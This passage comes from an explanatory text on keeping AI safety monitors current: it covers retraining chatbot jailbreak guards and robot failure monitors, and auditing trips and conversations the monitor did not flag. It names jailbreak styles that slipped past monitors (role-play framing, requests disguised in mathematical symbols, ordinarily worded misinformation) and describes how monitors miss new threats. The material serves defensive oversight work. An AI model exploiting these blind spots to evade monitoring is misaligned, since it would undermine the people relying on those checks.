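| Requests framed as role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests disguised in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Training on the earlier threats raised the average score for the next one from 55 to 62, and training on the threat itself raised it to 98. Most of the improvement therefore came only after someone had identified the threat. Selection probably exaggerates this pattern, because a threat that the model already handled well would not have led to retraining. The scores also reflect false alarms. The original model caught 97% of the harmful role-play requests but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones.

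A monitor might avoid the wait for a person by retraining itself whenever it meets something unfamiliar. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, built one that uses Mahalanobis distance as the trigger. In their tests, it flagged 95.5% of unseen jailbreaks as unfamiliar and typically needed two updates to reach its best performance against a new attack. But when Ming and colleagues tested it on their threats, it never flagged either type of misinformation as unfamiliar, because the wording was ordinary, so it never learned to block them.

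Sangfor's system also looks for unfamiliar conversations, but it compares their meaning instead of their surface form. It groups conversations that are far from anything in the training data and sends any group of 30 or more to staff. Even so, Ming and colleagues report that new types of harm are discovered mainly through customers, such as a bank that noticed the system was letting through requests for help with gambling.

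### Retraining a robot's monitor

A robot's monitor has to learn more slowly, from supervised use. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a system, Sirius-Fleet, on 12 simulated and 10 physical tasks over three rounds of 100 runs per task. In the first round, people watched every run and took over when they thought a robot needed help. The system labelled the moments before each takeover as failures and trained a classifier on them, alongside a detector of unfamiliar states. In the next two rounds, the system asked for human supervision only when the monitor predicted a problem. With this help, the robots completed more than 95% of their tasks on average.

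From the second round on, the monitor influences its own labels. If it misses a failure, nobody is called to take over, and the moments before the failure may enter the log as normal operation. Sirius-Fleet makes its detector of unfamiliar states less sensitive on tasks where people intervene less often. This makes sense if the robots have improved. But interventions can also become rarer because the monitor is missing failures, and the detector would then become less sensitive when it should not.

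The delivery company could run a similar cycle with its safety filter on. It should record the action the controller proposed and the one the filter chose instead, because engineers need both to work out later what the filter prevented.

Trips that the filter interrupted are as hard to label as those that operators stopped. The engineers can again replay them in a simulator, or leave them unlabelled, as Yu and colleagues did with the steps before a collision. Yu and colleagues point out that a learner with a fixed log can't correct a region it has labelled wrongly. A company with working robots can collect new data to correct the error, for instance by having staff drive a test robot through the doubtful situation on a closed course.

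The engineers then refit the monitor to the old and new records together and test it on trips made after all of them. They should also check that it still detects older kinds of violation as well as it did before. Sangfor releases a new version only if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has dropped by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The test also has to use the robots' current software, for the reason Terrosi and colleagues found.

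Finally, the engineers have to set a new threshold, because the new model's scores may not be on the same scale as the old model's. The violations logged since deployment are a poor sample for this. If the monitor catches and prevents 180 of 200 violations in a million trips, as in the earlier example, only the 20 it missed remain in the log. A threshold based on those alone would be set for the hardest cases and would probably cause a huge number of false alarms. To get a fair sample, staff would have to add the 180 prevented violations, after separating them from about 10,000 false alarms.

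### Auditing trips without an alarm

The random audit suggested earlier for unrecorded scrapes can also find violations the monitor missed, if staff review trips it did not flag. The sample is valid whatever the monitor's weaknesses, because the monitor does not affect which trips staff check.

Missed violations are even rarer than the scrapes, though. In the example above, there are 20 among about 990,000 unflagged trips, or one in 49,500. If staff reviewed 10,000 of those trips, they would have only an 18% chance of finding any. If they found none, they could conclude from the rule of three only that there were probably fewer than 300 among all the unflagged trips.

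Staff can find more missed violations per review by making high-scoring trips more likely to be reviewed. If 12 of the 20 missed violations were among the 10,000 unflagged trips with the highest scores, staff could find all 12 by reviewing only those trips. They can still estimate the total number of misses by weighting each one they find by the inverse of its chance of being reviewed. But a new kind of violation that resembles ordinary driving would have a low score, so staff also have to review some trips chosen regardless of score.

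Auditing a chatbot's unflagged conversations is more practical if harmful ones are more common. If one in 1,000 is harmful, reviewing 3,000 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. For a new kind of misuse that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a 95% chance requires reviewing 300,000. A language model could do most of the reading, but it may miss the same harmful conversations as the monitor, especially if both learned from similar data.

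If the monitor scores a new kind of violation as safe, neither its alarms nor its own labels will reveal it. The company then has to learn of it from random audits, customers, testers or a sensor that registers the damage.

Even after the first discovery, collecting enough examples can take a long time. If wheels drop into tram rails three times in a million trips, the fleet would need about ten million trips to collect the 30 examples that Sangfor asks for. The engineers would do better to write a rule about tram rails after the first incident.
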